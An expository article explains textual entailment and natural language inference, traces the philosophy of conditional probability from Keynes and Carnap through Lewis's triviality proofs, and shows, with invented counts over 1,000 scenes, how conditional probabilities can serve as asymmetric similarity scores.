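# Textual entailment, conditional probability and the scoring of semantic similarity

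## Entailment, similarity and conditional probability in one example

One text entails another when someone who reads the first may conclude that the second is true. For example, a reader of "Maria ate an apple on the train" may conclude that Maria ate some fruit. Computer scientists care about textual entailment because many language tasks depend on it. A program that answers questions has to find passages that support an answer in different words, and a summary should contain nothing that its source doesn't support. Texts often make a statement likely but not certain, and since 2005 researchers have described such cases with conditional probability, the probability that a statement is true given a text. They have also used these probabilities to score how similar two texts are. Unusually for a measure of similarity, such a score can change when the two texts swap places.

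The most widely cited definition of textual entailment comes from *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* by Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006), a report on the first public contest for programs that recognise entailment. On this definition, a text T entails a hypothesis H when people who read T would normally conclude that H is "most likely true". Later papers mostly call T the "premise". The reader takes the premise as given and judges whether the hypothesis is true in light of it. One premise from the contest is a news sentence about how Norway's most famous painting, "The Scream" by Edvard Munch, was recovered almost three months after it was stolen from an Oslo museum. This premise entails the hypothesis "Edvard Munch painted 'The Scream'". Entailment has a direction, because the hypothesis does not entail that the painting was stolen.

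Textual entailment is also looser than entailment in logic. Anyone who reads "There are Algerians in Paris" may conclude that there are Algerians in France, but only because most people know where Paris is. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) uses this pair to show how much ordinary background knowledge textual entailment allows. The conclusion doesn't follow by logic alone, because Paris could come to belong to another country. The contest's organisers went further and accepted conclusions that are only very probable. For example, they marked "The national language of Yemen is Arabic" as entailed by a premise that describes Yemen as an Arab, Islamic and independent state, though such a state might have no national language.

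### Three labels

A hypothesis that does not follow from a premise may still be compatible with it, or the premise may rule it out. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of sorting pairs accordingly, with the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 such pairs by showing paid workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asking for three new captions. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave these examples:

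- Entailment, a caption that is definitely true of the photo: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral, a caption that might be true: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction, a caption that is definitely false: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

"A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences describe the same sinking, but both can be true if there were two. Bowman and colleagues removed most of this doubt by tying the premise and hypothesis to the same photographed scene, although the annotators never saw the photograph. Even so, when four more people labelled about 57,000 of the pairs, all five labels matched in only 58% of cases. Agreement was weakest for neutral, as one would expect, since "might be true" covers everything from a remote possibility to a near certainty. Most current systems for the task are NLI models,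 neural networks that learn from labels like these.

### Same meaning, entailment, same topic

Researchers who wanted finer distinctions than three labels could draw on the tradition of similarity scoring. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual scale, which runs from 0 for no overlap in meaning to 5 for sentences that mean the same. "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" score 5. A sentence about a woman playing the violin and one about a young lady who enjoys listening to the guitar score 1, because they share only a topic.

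Two texts can be closely related in topic without being similar in meaning. Cer and colleagues give the example of "night" and "day", which are closely related but not particularly similar. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related?* (Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad, 2021) gives a pair of sentences, "There was a lemon tree next to the house" and "The boy enjoyed reading under the lemon tree". Most people find them highly related, yet neither entails the other and they are not paraphrases. Abdalla and colleagues also collected new relatedness judgements for sentence pairs that already had similarity scores, and found that the two rankings often differed. Within each one-point band of the similarity scale, the correlation between them was between 0.19 and 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

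In principle, entailment distinguishes these cases. Two sentences with the same meaning entail each other, a more specific sentence entails a vaguer one but not vice versa, and sentences that merely share a topic need not entail each other at all. Similarity scores distinguish them less clearly. The scale's example for a score of 4 is the pair "Two boys on a couch are playing video games" and "Two boys are playing a video game". The first sentence entails the second, but not vice versa. If one is a source and the other its summary, the score is 4 whichever is which, but a summary that leaves out the couch is fine, while one that adds it contains a detail the summariser made up.

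No refinement of the scale would help, because the measure is symmetric by construction. The same is true of the most common automatic score, cosine similarity. A program represents each sentence as a vector, a list of numbers, and computes

cos(s₁, s₂) = (v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖),

where v₁ and v₂ are the vectors and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Multiplication gives the same result in either order, so the score cannot depend on which sentence comes first. Researchers are still working on measures that can: *Role-Aware Neural Convex Divergence Heads for Asymmetric Representation Learning* (2026) keeps premise and hypothesis in fixed roles and tests whether a learned measure separates an entailing pair from the same pair reversed.

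The height of a similarity score is a weak guide to the direction of entailment. In *Annotating and analyzing the interactions between meaning relations* (Gold, Kovatchev and Zesch, 2019), people judged 520 sentence pairs for entailment each way, for paraphrase, for similarity from 0 to 5, and for which sentence was more specific. Pairs with entailment in both directions averaged 3.89 for similarity, and pairs with entailment in one direction averaged 3.21. That gap of 0.68 is smaller than the typical disagreement about a single pair, which had a standard deviation of 1.05. Specificity showed no clear trend with similarity. The principle that paraphrases entail each other did not fully hold either, since only 64% of the pairs that people called paraphrases had entailment in both directions. Part of this is due to loose instructions, which asked for "approximately the same meaning", but most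 people who collect paraphrases use instructions about as loose.

### A thousand scenes

To put a number on direction, we can ask in which situations each sentence would be true. A possible world is one complete way things could be. *A Probabilistic Setting and Lexical Cooccurrence Model for Textual Entailment* (Glickman and Dagan, 2005) describes it as an assignment of true or false to every statement. In formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that studies meaning with the tools of logic, a premise entails a hypothesis when the hypothesis is true in every possible world in which the premise is true. A statement's denotation is the set of worlds in which it is true.

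Nobody can list all possible worlds, so *From image descriptions to visual denotations* (Young, Lai and colleagues, 2014) uses photographs instead. A diagram in *Learning to Predict Denotational Probabilities For Modeling Entailment* (Lai and Hockenmaier, 2017) shows how phrases such as "child play" and "girl play on beach" nest inside one another. The example here also uses playing children, with invented counts. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely scenes, and somebody has checked four statements against each of them.

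| Statement | True in | Prior | Also true with B | Probability given B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: a girl is playing on a beach | 20 | 0.02 | – | – |
| A: a child is playing | 200 | 0.2 | 20 | 1 |
| C: a child is playing soccer | 50 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.1 |
| D: someone is wearing shoes | 800 | 0.8 | 12 | 0.6 |

All 50 of the soccer scenes are among the 200 in which a child is playing.

The probability of a statement is the share of scenes in which it is true. A child is playing in 200 scenes out of 1,000, so P(A) = 0.2. This is the prior of A, its probability before anyone takes a premise into account. The conditional probability P(A | B), read "the probability of A given B", is what the share becomes once B is known to be true. One throws out the 980 scenes in which no girl is playing on a beach and counts again among the 20 that remain. As a formula,

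P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

The division rescales the probabilities of the remaining scenes so that they add up to 1. A premise that is true in no scene has no conditional probabilities, because that would require dividing by zero. In classical logic, by contrast, a contradiction entails every statement.

With B as the premise and A as the hypothesis, P(A | B) = 20/20 = 1. Every scene with a girl playing on a beach is a scene with a child playing, so this is strict entailment. In the other direction, P(B | A) = 20/200 = 0.1. Somebody who knows only that a child is playing should put the chance that it is a girl on a beach at one in ten. Together, the two probabilities show that B is the more specific statement, which the score of 4 for the boys and their video game does not show. Combining 1 and 0.1 into a single symmetric score loses this information again.

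For soccer, P(C | B) = 2/20 = 0.1, which happens to equal P(B | A). P(B | A) is low because it measures an entailment in reverse: a girl playing on a beach entails a child playing, but a child playing does not entail a girl playing on a beach. Soccer and the beach have no entailment in either direction, as P(B | C) = 2/50 = 0.04 confirms. Both directions must therefore be computed to tell whether a value of 0.1 comes from a premise that is too general or from one about something else.

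Learning that a girl is playing on a beach doubles the probability of C, that a child is playing soccer, from 0.05 to 0.1, though it remains improbable. The same information lowers the probability that someone is wearing shoes from 0.8 to P(D | B) = 12/20 = 0.6, which is still more likely than not. Anyone who used these conditional probabilities directly as similarity scores would rate "a girl is playing on a beach" as six times more similar to "someone is wearing shoes" than to "a child is playing soccer", purely because shoes are common. Glickman and Dagan therefore compare the conditional probability with the prior, and count a text as support for a hypothesis only if it raises the hypothesis's probability.

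The three NLI labels fit the scenes only roughly. B entails that a child is playing. The hypothesis "the beach is empty" is true in none of B's scenes, so it has probability 0 and is a contradiction. The soccer and shoes hypotheses are both neutral, although their probabilities are 0.1 and 0.6. The boundary between neutral and entailment is also imprecise. Using a collection of 31,783 photographs, Young and colleagues put the probability that someone is sitting, given that someone is eating lunch, at 0.962. People can eat lunch standing up, so this is not a strict entailment, but a reader might well call it "most likely true". Dagan and colleagues set no numerical cut-off. They told their annotators to accept very probable conclusions and to avoid pairs whose probability was positive but not clearly very high, which kept many borderline cases out of their data.

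The counts also depend on the collection. If the 1,000 scenes came from ski resorts, nearly everyone would wear something on their feet and there would be almost no girls on beaches. If some scenes are more likely than others, we have to add up their weights instead of counting them, which changes the probabilities of soccer and shoes again. P(A | B) stays at 1 under any weighting that leaves B possible, because a girl is a child in every scene. Any value between 0 and 1 therefore requires a decision about which scenes are likely, while strict entailment does not.

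### Three questions

The meaning of such a number is less clear outside an invented collection, because a premise about one stolen painting does not come from a box of 1,000 equally likely scenes. The probability of a hypothesis given that premise might be a frequency in some larger set of cases, or the confidence that a reader has or ought to have. Philosophers were arguing about what it means for one statement to be probable given another long before anyone built a program to estimate that probability.

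Researchers have estimated the conditional probability by counting photographs, asking people for their estimates and training neural networks. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (2025) includes a prompt for writing new premises in five bands, including "highly likely", "neutral" and "contradict", where the hypothesis has a probability of about 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. On that scale, soccer on the beach would fall in the "contradict" band even though it is possible. Labels and probabilities are evidently not interchangeable, and a method that produces one need not produce the other.

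One current use of the number is to estimate a language model's uncertainty by sampling several answers to the same question and comparing them in pairs. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) sorts existing methods into those that compare answers by cosine similarity and those that use an NLI model to judge whether each answer entails the other. Some entailment methods keep only a yes-or-no result, while others keep the NLI model's graded scores and treat them as probabilities.

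## What it means for one statement to be probable given another, 1921 to 1986

In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability*, which treats probability as a logical relation between premises and a conclusion. Premises that entail a conclusion make it certain, while other premises may still justify some degree of belief in it. Keynes thought logic fixes the right degree, whoever is reasoning. No statement is therefore probable by itself. In the opening chapter, which MacTutor's *Keynes* reproduces, Keynes compares this to distance, because a place can only be distant from some other place. He also believed many of these degrees have no numerical value, so his theory offers no general way to calculate P(A | B).

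### Partial entailment

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted to give a numerical value to the probability of one statement given another. His *On Inductive Logic* (1945) outlined the system that he later set out in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He starts from a simple formal language with names for individuals and properties. A complete description in this language states whether each individual has each property. The "range" of a statement is the set of complete descriptions in which it is true, much like a denotation. A premise entails a hypothesis when the premise's range lies entirely inside the hypothesis's range.

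To allow for degrees, Carnap gives each complete description a positive weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. If m(B) is the total weight of the range of B, then B confirms A to the degree

c(A, B) = m(A and B) / m(B).

This is the formula for P(A | B), with weighted descriptions instead of counted scenes. A value of 3/4 means that three quarters of the premise's range, by weight, lies inside the hypothesis's range. Carnap describes this as partial implication.

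The formula works with any positive weights, but the answers depend on which weights one picks. In a world of three swans, described in a language whose only property is being white, there are eight complete descriptions, since each swan is either white or not. If each description weighs 1/8, the probability that the third swan is white, given that the first two are, is (1/8) / (2/8) = 1/2. It was also 1/2 before anyone had seen a swan. Carnap shows that a longer series makes no difference. The probability is still 1/2 after a hundred white swans, so nobody who used these weights could learn from experience.

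Carnap preferred to give equal weight to each possible number of white swans. There can be none, one, two or three, so each number gets 1/4. Only one description has three white swans, so it gets the full 1/4. Three descriptions have two white swans, so they get 1/12 each. The probability that the third swan is white, given that the first two are, is now (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4. This answer is more sensible, but Carnap admitted that only the measure's results justify choosing it, not its definition. In 1952 he published a family of measures with a parameter that sets how quickly observations outweigh the starting assumptions. Philosophers have never agreed on a measure that logic alone requires.

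### Frequency and belief

Carnap accepted that "probability" also has another meaning, the long-run frequency of one property among things that have a second property, and he thought that supporters of the two concepts had been arguing about different things. Reichenbach, in *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, points out that frequencies need a premise too, since a face of a die has a probability of 1/6 only if somebody throws the die. He therefore gives probability the logical form of an implication.

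The philosopher Frank Ramsey doubted that Keynes's logical relations exist, since he could not perceive any. *Truth and Probability*, which Ramsey wrote in 1926, treats a probability as one person's degree of belief, which can be measured by the bets that person would accept. The degree of belief in A given B corresponds to the odds at which the person would bet on A if the bet counted only when B is true. Ramsey warned that this differs from the degree of belief in "if B, then A".

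Suppose the premise B is that thieves stole "The Scream" from a museum in Oslo, and the hypothesis A is that they demanded a ransom. On the logical reading, P(A | B) is the share, by weight, of the worlds with this theft in which the thieves demand a ransom. On the frequency reading, it is the share of thefts with a ransom demand, which depends on whether one counts all art thefts, thefts from museums or thefts in Norway. On the belief reading, it depends on the reader, and an art detective may well give different odds from a tourist. All three follow the same rules of probability, so one can't tell from a number alone which of them it measures.

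### "If" and the material conditional

P(C | B) generally differs from the probability that the sentence "if B, then C" is true when that sentence is read as the material conditional of elementary logic. The material conditional is equivalent to "not B, or C", so it is false only when B is true and C is false.

In the 1,000 scenes of the earlier example, B is "a girl is playing on a beach" and C is "a child is playing soccer". B is false in 980 scenes, and both statements are true in 2 more, so the material conditional is true in 982 scenes and has a probability of 0.982. P(C | B) is only 0.1. The general relation is

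P(not B, or C) = 1 − P(B) × (1 − P(C | B)).

The probability of a material conditional approaches 1 as its premise becomes less likely, whatever the hypothesis. "If a girl is playing on a beach, the beach is empty" has a probability of 0.98 when read as a material conditional.

The problem also arises outside probability. *The Logic of Conditionals* (Adams, 1965) collects everyday arguments that are valid for the material conditional but that nobody would accept. In one, the premise is that John is coming on the 10 o'clock plane, and the conclusion is that if he is not on it, he will be on the 11 o'clock plane. Suppose John has sent a telegram saying he will be on the 10 o'clock plane or, failing that, the 2 o'clock plane. Anyone who has read the telegram has good reason to accept the premise and reject the conclusion.

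Adams suggested judging conditionals by bets instead. A bet on "if B, then C" wins if B and C are both true, loses if B is true and C is false, and lapses if B is false. Someone is justified in asserting the conditional when the bet is much more likely to win than to lose. Of the 1,000 scenes, the bet on soccer wins in 2, loses in 18 and lapses in 980. The material conditional is so probable because it is also true in the 980 scenes where the bet lapses.

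Philosophers now use "Adams's thesis" to mean that a person can assert "if B, then C" to the degree P(C | B), where P is that person's degrees of belief. The simplest explanation would be that "if B, then C" is a statement of its own, different from the material conditional, whose probability of being true is always P(C | B). Bradley, who calls this stronger claim Adams's thesis, writes that introspection and evidence about how people reason both strongly support it. In *Probability and Conditionals*, Stalnaker (1970) tried to develop an account of conditionals that satisfies the stronger claim. On his account, "if B, then C" is true when C would be true after the smallest change to the facts that makes B true.

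### Lewis's proof

Lewis (1976), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, proved that no statement B → C with one fixed meaning can satisfy P(B → C) = P(C | B) for every probability function P that gives B a positive probability. The proof assumes that B → C obeys the ordinary laws of probability and that the premise B leaves the hypothesis C open, so that "B and C" and "B and not C" both have positive probabilities.

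1. By assumption, P(B → C) = P(C | B).
2. Suppose somebody learns that C is true. Their new probabilities also form a probability function, so the assumption applies to it as well: P(B → C | C) = P(C | B and C) = 1.
3. Suppose they learn instead that C is false. In the same way, P(B → C | not C) = P(C | B and not C) = 0.
4. Any statement's probability is an average over the cases in which C is true and false: P(B → C) = P(B → C | C) × P(C) + P(B → C | not C) × P(not C).
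5. Putting in the values from steps 2 and 3 gives P(B → C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not C) = P(C).
6. From steps 1 and 5, P(C | B) = P(C).

If this were right, a premise could never change the probability of a hypothesis that it leaves open. Lewis's counterexample is a fair die, for which the probability of a six is 1/6, but 1/3 given that the number is even. In the 1,000 scenes, the proof would make 0.1 equal to 0.05. The problem comes from steps 2 and 3, which make the conditional true in all 50 soccer scenes and false in the other 950. "If a girl is playing on a beach, a child is playing soccer" would then be true in exactly the same scenes as "a child is playing soccer".

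Only very poor languages avoid the result, those without three possible statements that exclude one another. Philosophers therefore call it a triviality result.

### Replies to the proof

Many critics have questioned the use of learning in steps 2 and 3. Some argue that the equation might hold only for probability functions that could represent somebody's beliefs, and that "no child is playing soccer" is perhaps too vague to be everything a person learns. Others object that a reasonable person never becomes completely certain of the evidence. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, accepted both points and proved the result again, deriving a contradiction without the disputed steps. One proof uses only a finite list of maximally specific pieces of evidence, and the other lets evidence raise a probability to some value below 1.

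Hajek's argument, which does not involve learning, is that when there are finitely many probability values, there are always more distinct conditional probabilities than unconditional ones. In the 1,000 scenes, the probability of any statement is a whole number of thousandths. The probability of soccer given that *no* girl is playing on a beach is 48/980, or about 0.04898, which is not a whole number of thousandths, so no statement about the scenes has that probability. Dividing the scenes more finely does not help, because it creates new conditional probabilities too.

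One can also give up the assumption that "if" has a fixed meaning. Perhaps B → C expresses a different statement for each person, depending on what they believe. Lewis agreed that his proofs do not refute this view. But on this view, two people who disagree about "if B, then C" may not be disagreeing about the same statement. Hajek's counting argument still applies wherever the number of probability values is finite.

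Adams, more radically, denied that conditionals are true or false in the ordinary sense. On his view, a conditional with a false first part is like a lapsed bet, so only the cases in which the first part is true count. That gives 2 out of 20, or 0.1, which is the correct result. Schwarz discusses an early manuscript in which Lewis considered a similar idea, treating "C if A" as presupposing A and measuring its probability only among the cases in which A holds. Schwarz argues, against another philosopher, that this proposal escapes the triviality results. If it does, that is because these "probabilities" don't obey the ordinary laws, so step 4 of the proof can't be used.

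In a 1986 postscript, Lewis adopted Frank Jackson's explanation, which keeps the material conditional. Someone who says "if B, then C" asserts only "not B, or C", but signals that they would stand by it even if they learned B. This would explain why people can say "Fred will not study, and if he does he still won't pass". It also explains Adams's thesis, since a person who learns B would stand by "not B, or C" only if P(C | B) is high.

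Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, defends the equation itself. He argues that Lewis asks too much of a rational requirement, and that Lewis later stopped doing so in other contexts. The dispute about "if" is therefore still open. But nobody in it has found an ordinary statement, true or false in each possible world, whose probability is always P(C | B), and the proofs give good reason to think none exists. P(C | B) relates two statements and is not, in general, the probability of a third. In particular, P(C | B) = 0.1 does not mean there is a 10% chance that B entails C. B certainly does not entail C, because a girl can play on a beach when no child is playing soccer.

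### High probability and increased probability

"The premise makes the hypothesis probable" can mean either that P(A | B) is high or that P(A | B) is higher than P(A). In the preface to the 1962 edition of his book, Carnap called the first "firmness" and the second "increase in firmness", and conceded that he had not always distinguished the two.

The soccer and shoes examples from the 1,000 scenes show that a high probability and an increase in probability don't imply each other. Given the girl on the beach, a test for high probability with a threshold of one half would accept the shoes and reject the soccer. A test for an increase, such as the 2005 definition of textual entailment, would accept the soccer and reject the shoes.

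High probability has a logical advantage over an increase in probability. If a hypothesis is highly probable given B, everything it entails is at least as probable, but a statement whose probability B raises can entail one whose probability B lowers. For example, "a child is playing soccer" entails "a child is playing soccer or someone is wearing shoes". B raises the probability of the first statement from 0.05 to 0.1. The second had a prior of at least 0.8, because shoes alone are that common, but given B it is true in at most 14 of the 20 scenes, or 0.7. B therefore supports the first statement and counts against the second. Anyone who defines entailment by an increase in probability has to accept such cases or add a further condition.

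Whether B raises the probability of A also depends on when one takes the prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* notes that if probability is read as a person's degree of belief, evidence the person already knows no longer confirms anything, because P(A | B) and P(A) are then the same or nearly so. Carnap's own measure avoids this because its prior comes from the initial weights, before any evidence. A program that compares P(A | B) with P(A) likewise needs a prior that doesn't already include the premise B.

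### Premises of probability zero

The formula P(A and B) / P(B) has no value when P(B) = 0. This matters because some statements that could be true, and not only contradictions, have a probability of zero. On Carnap's preferred measure, a general law such as "all ravens are black" has a probability of zero if there are infinitely many individuals. The law still entails that the raven in the garden is black, so we would like the probability of that statement given the law to be 1.

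Adams set the value to 1 by convention whenever the premise has a probability of zero, and admitted that the choice was arbitrary. This convention gives the right answer for the black raven, but it also gives a value of 1 for the hypothesis that the raven in the garden is *not* black.

The philosopher Karl Popper found a better solution, which he presented in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). Popper takes P(A | B) as the basic quantity and defines P(A) as the probability of A given a logical truth. In place of the division he has a rule of multiplication,

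P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C),

in which the letters stand for any statements. If C is a logical truth and P(B) is positive, one can divide both sides by P(B) and get the usual formula back. If P(B) is zero, P(A | B) can still have a definite value, so the law about ravens can give "the raven is black" a probability of 1 and "the raven is not black" a probability of 0. Given a contradiction, every hypothesis gets the value 1, in agreement with classical logic. But Popper's rules do not determine the values for most premises of probability zero. Somebody still has to supply them, as with Carnap's weights.

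### Ranking documents by implication

In 1986 the computer scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen brought these ideas to information retrieval, the study of how to find documents that meet a request. He proposed ranking documents by the probability that each one implies the query. Sebastiani (1995), in *A Note on Logic and Information Retrieval*, writes this as P(d → n), where d represents the document and n the user's information need. Earlier probabilistic systems estimated relevance from users' judgements of documents. Fuhr (1992) explains that van Rijsbergen replaced this subjective definition of a correct answer with uncertain inference, in which the system tries to derive the query from the document.

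Van Rijsbergen ruled out the material conditional, under which an empty or false document would imply every query. He left the choice of logic open but suggested Stalnaker's conditional as a candidate. Lewis had already shown how to calculate its probability by a method he called imaging, which moves the probability of each world where the premise is false to the most similar world where it is true. Suppose three worlds each have a probability of 1/3, the premise is true only in worlds 1 and 2, and world 2 is the one most similar to world 3. Imaging moves world 3's probability to world 2, which then has 2/3, whereas ordinary conditional probability gives worlds 1 and 2 half each. P(d → n) on Stalnaker's logic is therefore not the same as P(n | d), and calculating it requires a measure of similarity between worlds as well as their probabilities.

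Researchers found this hard to put into practice. *Information Retrieval by Logical Imaging* reports that earlier attempts had little success. Most of them treated each document as a possible world, and the paper proposes treating each *term* as a world instead. Sebastiani complains that researchers disagreed about what the arrow meant. Some wanted d → n to be true in one particular interpretation, while others wanted a proof of n from d.

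In a much simpler version, documents and queries are sets of words, and the score is the share of the query's words that occur in the document. For the query "girl beach" and a document indexed under "girl", "dog", "ball" and "beach", the score is 2/2 = 1. The share of the document's words that occur in the query is only 2/4 = 0.5. A search engine needs the first score, because a good document may contain far more than the user asked for.

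## From conditional probabilities to similarity scores

In *Features of Similarity*, the psychologist Tversky (1977) proposed a general formula for similarity. One special case of it is the share of a query's words that occur in a document. Most theories at the time represented things as points in a space and similarity as closeness, which made similarity symmetric because distance is the same in both directions. Tversky doubted this symmetry because people say that a son resembles his father but seldom that a father resembles his son.

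To test the idea, he chose 21 pairs of countries, each with one more prominent member, and asked 69 Israeli students which of two phrases they preferred. For one pair, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 chose the reverse. In all 21 pairs, most students put the less prominent country first. This could be just a habit of phrasing, so two more groups of 77 students rated the similarity of the same pairs on a 20-point scale, with the countries in opposite orders. The average rating was again higher when the less prominent country came first. In another experiment, which used no phrases, 32 people saw two block letters in quick succession and judged whether they were the same. When the letter they had to judge was part of the standard letter, as F is part of E, they wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time, compared with 12.4% when the standard was part of the other letter.

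Tversky explained these results by describing each thing as a set of features. The similarity of X to Y is

S(X, Y) = f(X and Y) / [f(X and Y) + α f(X without Y) + β f(Y without X)],

where "X and Y" stands for the features they share, "X without Y" for those that only X has, and f for the size or importance of a set. The weights α and β are zero or more. If they are equal, the score is symmetric. Tversky expected α to be larger when people judge how similar X is to Y, since they concentrate on X.

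With α = 1 and β = 0, only the features that X has and Y lacks lower the similarity score. If X is a query and Y a document, this gives the word-overlap score.

### Statements as sets of worlds

The same formula produces conditional probabilities if the sets contain possible worlds instead of features. Let X be the set of worlds in which the premise B is true, let Y be the set in which the hypothesis A is true, and let f be the probability of a set. With α = 1 and β = 0, the denominator is P(A and B) + P(B and not A), which equals P(B). The score is therefore P(A and B) / P(B) = P(A | B). Swapping the weights gives P(B | A).

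For the girl on the beach (B) and the playing child (A) in the 1,000 scenes, the two scores are 20/(20 + 0) = 1 and 20/(20 + 180) = 0.1.

Counting worlds instead of features reverses the direction of the asymmetry, because a more specific statement has more features but is true in fewer worlds. Suppose the features of A are "child" and "playing", and those of B are "child", "playing", "female" and "on a beach". With α = 1 and β = 0, counting features gives A a similarity of 1 to B, and B a similarity of 0.5 to A. Anyone who applies Tversky's index to texts must therefore say what the sets contain.

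Mu (2022), in *Similarity between Units of Natural Language*, proposes using the conditional probability between two texts as an asymmetric measure of their similarity. The proposal builds on the principle that paraphrases entail each other, which Mu traces to work by Dagan in 1999. If entailment scores 1 and its absence 0, multiplying the scores for the two directions gives 1 only for paraphrases. Mu replaces these binary scores with probabilities, so the product becomes a graded similarity score and each probability measures similarity in one direction. For "the girl" and "the child", the product is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1.

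This turns measuring similarity into estimating how well one text supports another, a problem that more researchers have studied. Mu also asks where the probabilities come from. If a text states that 90% of humans are right-handed and that Pat is human, a reader can take the probability that Pat is right-handed directly from the text. But if the text says that a boy hits a ball with a bat, somebody has to guess how likely he is to be playing in a baseball game. Mu cites an estimate of 78%.

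Psychologists have argued over a related proposal. Tenenbaum and Griffiths showed in 2001 that their Bayesian model of generalisation, which predicts how readily people extend a property from one thing to another, includes a version of Tversky's formula. Gentner replied that the match requires α = 0 and β = 1, and that this raises a problem about direction, because those values give no weight to the subject's features, which Tversky expected people to weigh more heavily. Poth (2022), in *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation*, argues that the Bayesian account should complement, not replace, explanations based on similarity.

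Tversky's experiments only weakly support using P(A | B) as a model of human similarity judgements. They show that direction matters, but the difference for letters was 17.1% against 12.4%, much smaller than the factor of ten for the girl and the child. Tversky himself considered symmetry a useful approximation in many contexts. The better reason to use P(A | B) is that for some purposes we want to know what follows from a text, regardless of what people would call similar.

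### One score from two directions

Several formulas combine p = P(A | B) and q = P(B | A) into a symmetric score. The table shows the results for B, the girl on the beach, paired with each of the other three statements.

| Score | Formula | A child is playing | A child is playing soccer | Someone is wearing shoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B as premise | p | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B as hypothesis | q | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.015 |
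| Minimum | min(p, q) | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.015 |
| Arithmetic mean | (p + q) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.308 |
| Geometric mean | √(pq) | 0.316 | 0.063 | 0.095 |
| Harmonic mean (Dice) | 2pq / (p + q) | 0.182 | 0.057 | 0.029 |
| Jaccard | pq / (p + q − pq) | 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.015 |

The geometric mean equals P(A and B) / √(P(A) × P(B)). This is the cosine similarity of the two statements if each is written as a vector of 1,000 numbers, with a 1 for every scene in which the statement is true and a 0 for every other scene. For the girl and the child, the cosine is 20 / (√20 × √200) = 0.316.

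The harmonic mean of P(A | B) and P(B | A) is the Dice coefficient, 2P(A and B) / (P(A) + P(B)). It is Tversky's index with both weights at one half. With both weights at 1, Tversky's index becomes the Jaccard index, P(A and B) / P(A or B), which is the share of scenes where both statements are true among those where at least one is true. The Dice coefficient equals 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard index, so the two rank all pairs in the same order.

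The arithmetic mean of the two conditional probabilities is a poor test of whether two texts mean the same thing. "A girl is playing on a beach" entails "something exists", but the probability in the other direction is only 0.02, so the pair scores (1 + 0.02)/2 = 0.51. The arithmetic and geometric means both rank the text about shoes above the one about soccer. The minimum, Dice and Jaccard rank soccer first, because shoes are so common that they are very little evidence that a girl is playing on a beach.

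For many tasks, a single direction is better than any of these combinations. Suppose we want to compare a text generated by a program with a reference.

- To check that the text covers everything in the reference, use P(reference | text).
- To check that the text adds nothing to the reference, use P(text | reference).
- To check that the two mean the same, use the minimum, which passes a threshold only if both directions do.

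As a summary of "a girl is playing on a beach", the sentence "a child is playing" scores 1 for the absence of additions and 0.1 for coverage. Low coverage is acceptable here because a summary has to leave things out. The same sentence would be a bad translation, and the lower of the two scores, 0.1, reflects this.

### Rules that the scores must obey

True conditional probabilities restrict one another, so a set of scores can be impossible even when each looks plausible by itself. P(A | B) × P(B) and P(B | A) × P(A) both equal P(A and B). If A and B can be true together, it follows that

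P(A | B) / P(B | A) = P(A) / P(B).

For the girl and the child, dividing each conditional probability by the prior of its hypothesis gives 10 in both directions (1/0.1 and 0.2/0.02). The difference between the two directions therefore depends only on the priors, and the score is always higher when the statement with the higher prior is the hypothesis. A symmetric score can be a true conditional probability only if all the statements have the same prior, and then no statement could be more specific than one it entails.

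This rule is hard to use as a test, since nobody knows the prior of an ordinary sentence. With three statements, the priors cancel out:

P(A | B) × P(B | C) × P(C | A) = P(B | A) × P(C | B) × P(A | C).

If C is "a child is playing soccer", the left side is 1 × 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01 and the right side is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01. Amarger, Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Constraint Propagation with Imprecise Conditional Probabilities*, call this the generalised Bayes' theorem and state it for any number of statements in a circle. The theorem lets us test a program's scores without knowing the correct ones. If the two products differ, at least one of the six scores is wrong. If they agree, the scores may still be wrong. Cosine similarity always passes the test because its two products contain the same numbers.

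Adding a claim to a hypothesis cannot make it more probable, because the original claim is true in every world where both are true. Given the girl on the beach, "a child is playing soccer and someone is wearing shoes" has a probability of at most 0.1, however common shoes are.

The effect is large for longer texts. Suppose a summary makes ten claims, each with a probability of 0.95 given the source. The probability that the whole summary is true can range from 0.5 to 0.95, and is about 0.60 if the claims are independent. A summary with only one such claim gets 0.95. P(summary | source) measures whether everything in the summary is true, so it favours short summaries over long ones of equal quality. The share of claims that the source supports need not fall as the summary gets longer.

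### Chains of similar texts

If one text strictly entails a second, and the second entails a third, then the first entails the third. High conditional probabilities don't chain this way. Imagine 1,000 birds, of which 950 can fly and 10 are penguins. The probability of being a bird given being a penguin is 1, and the probability of flying given being a bird is 0.95, but the probability of flying given being a penguin is 0. Amarger and colleagues point out that when the second of these probabilities is below 1, the third can take any value from 0 to 1.

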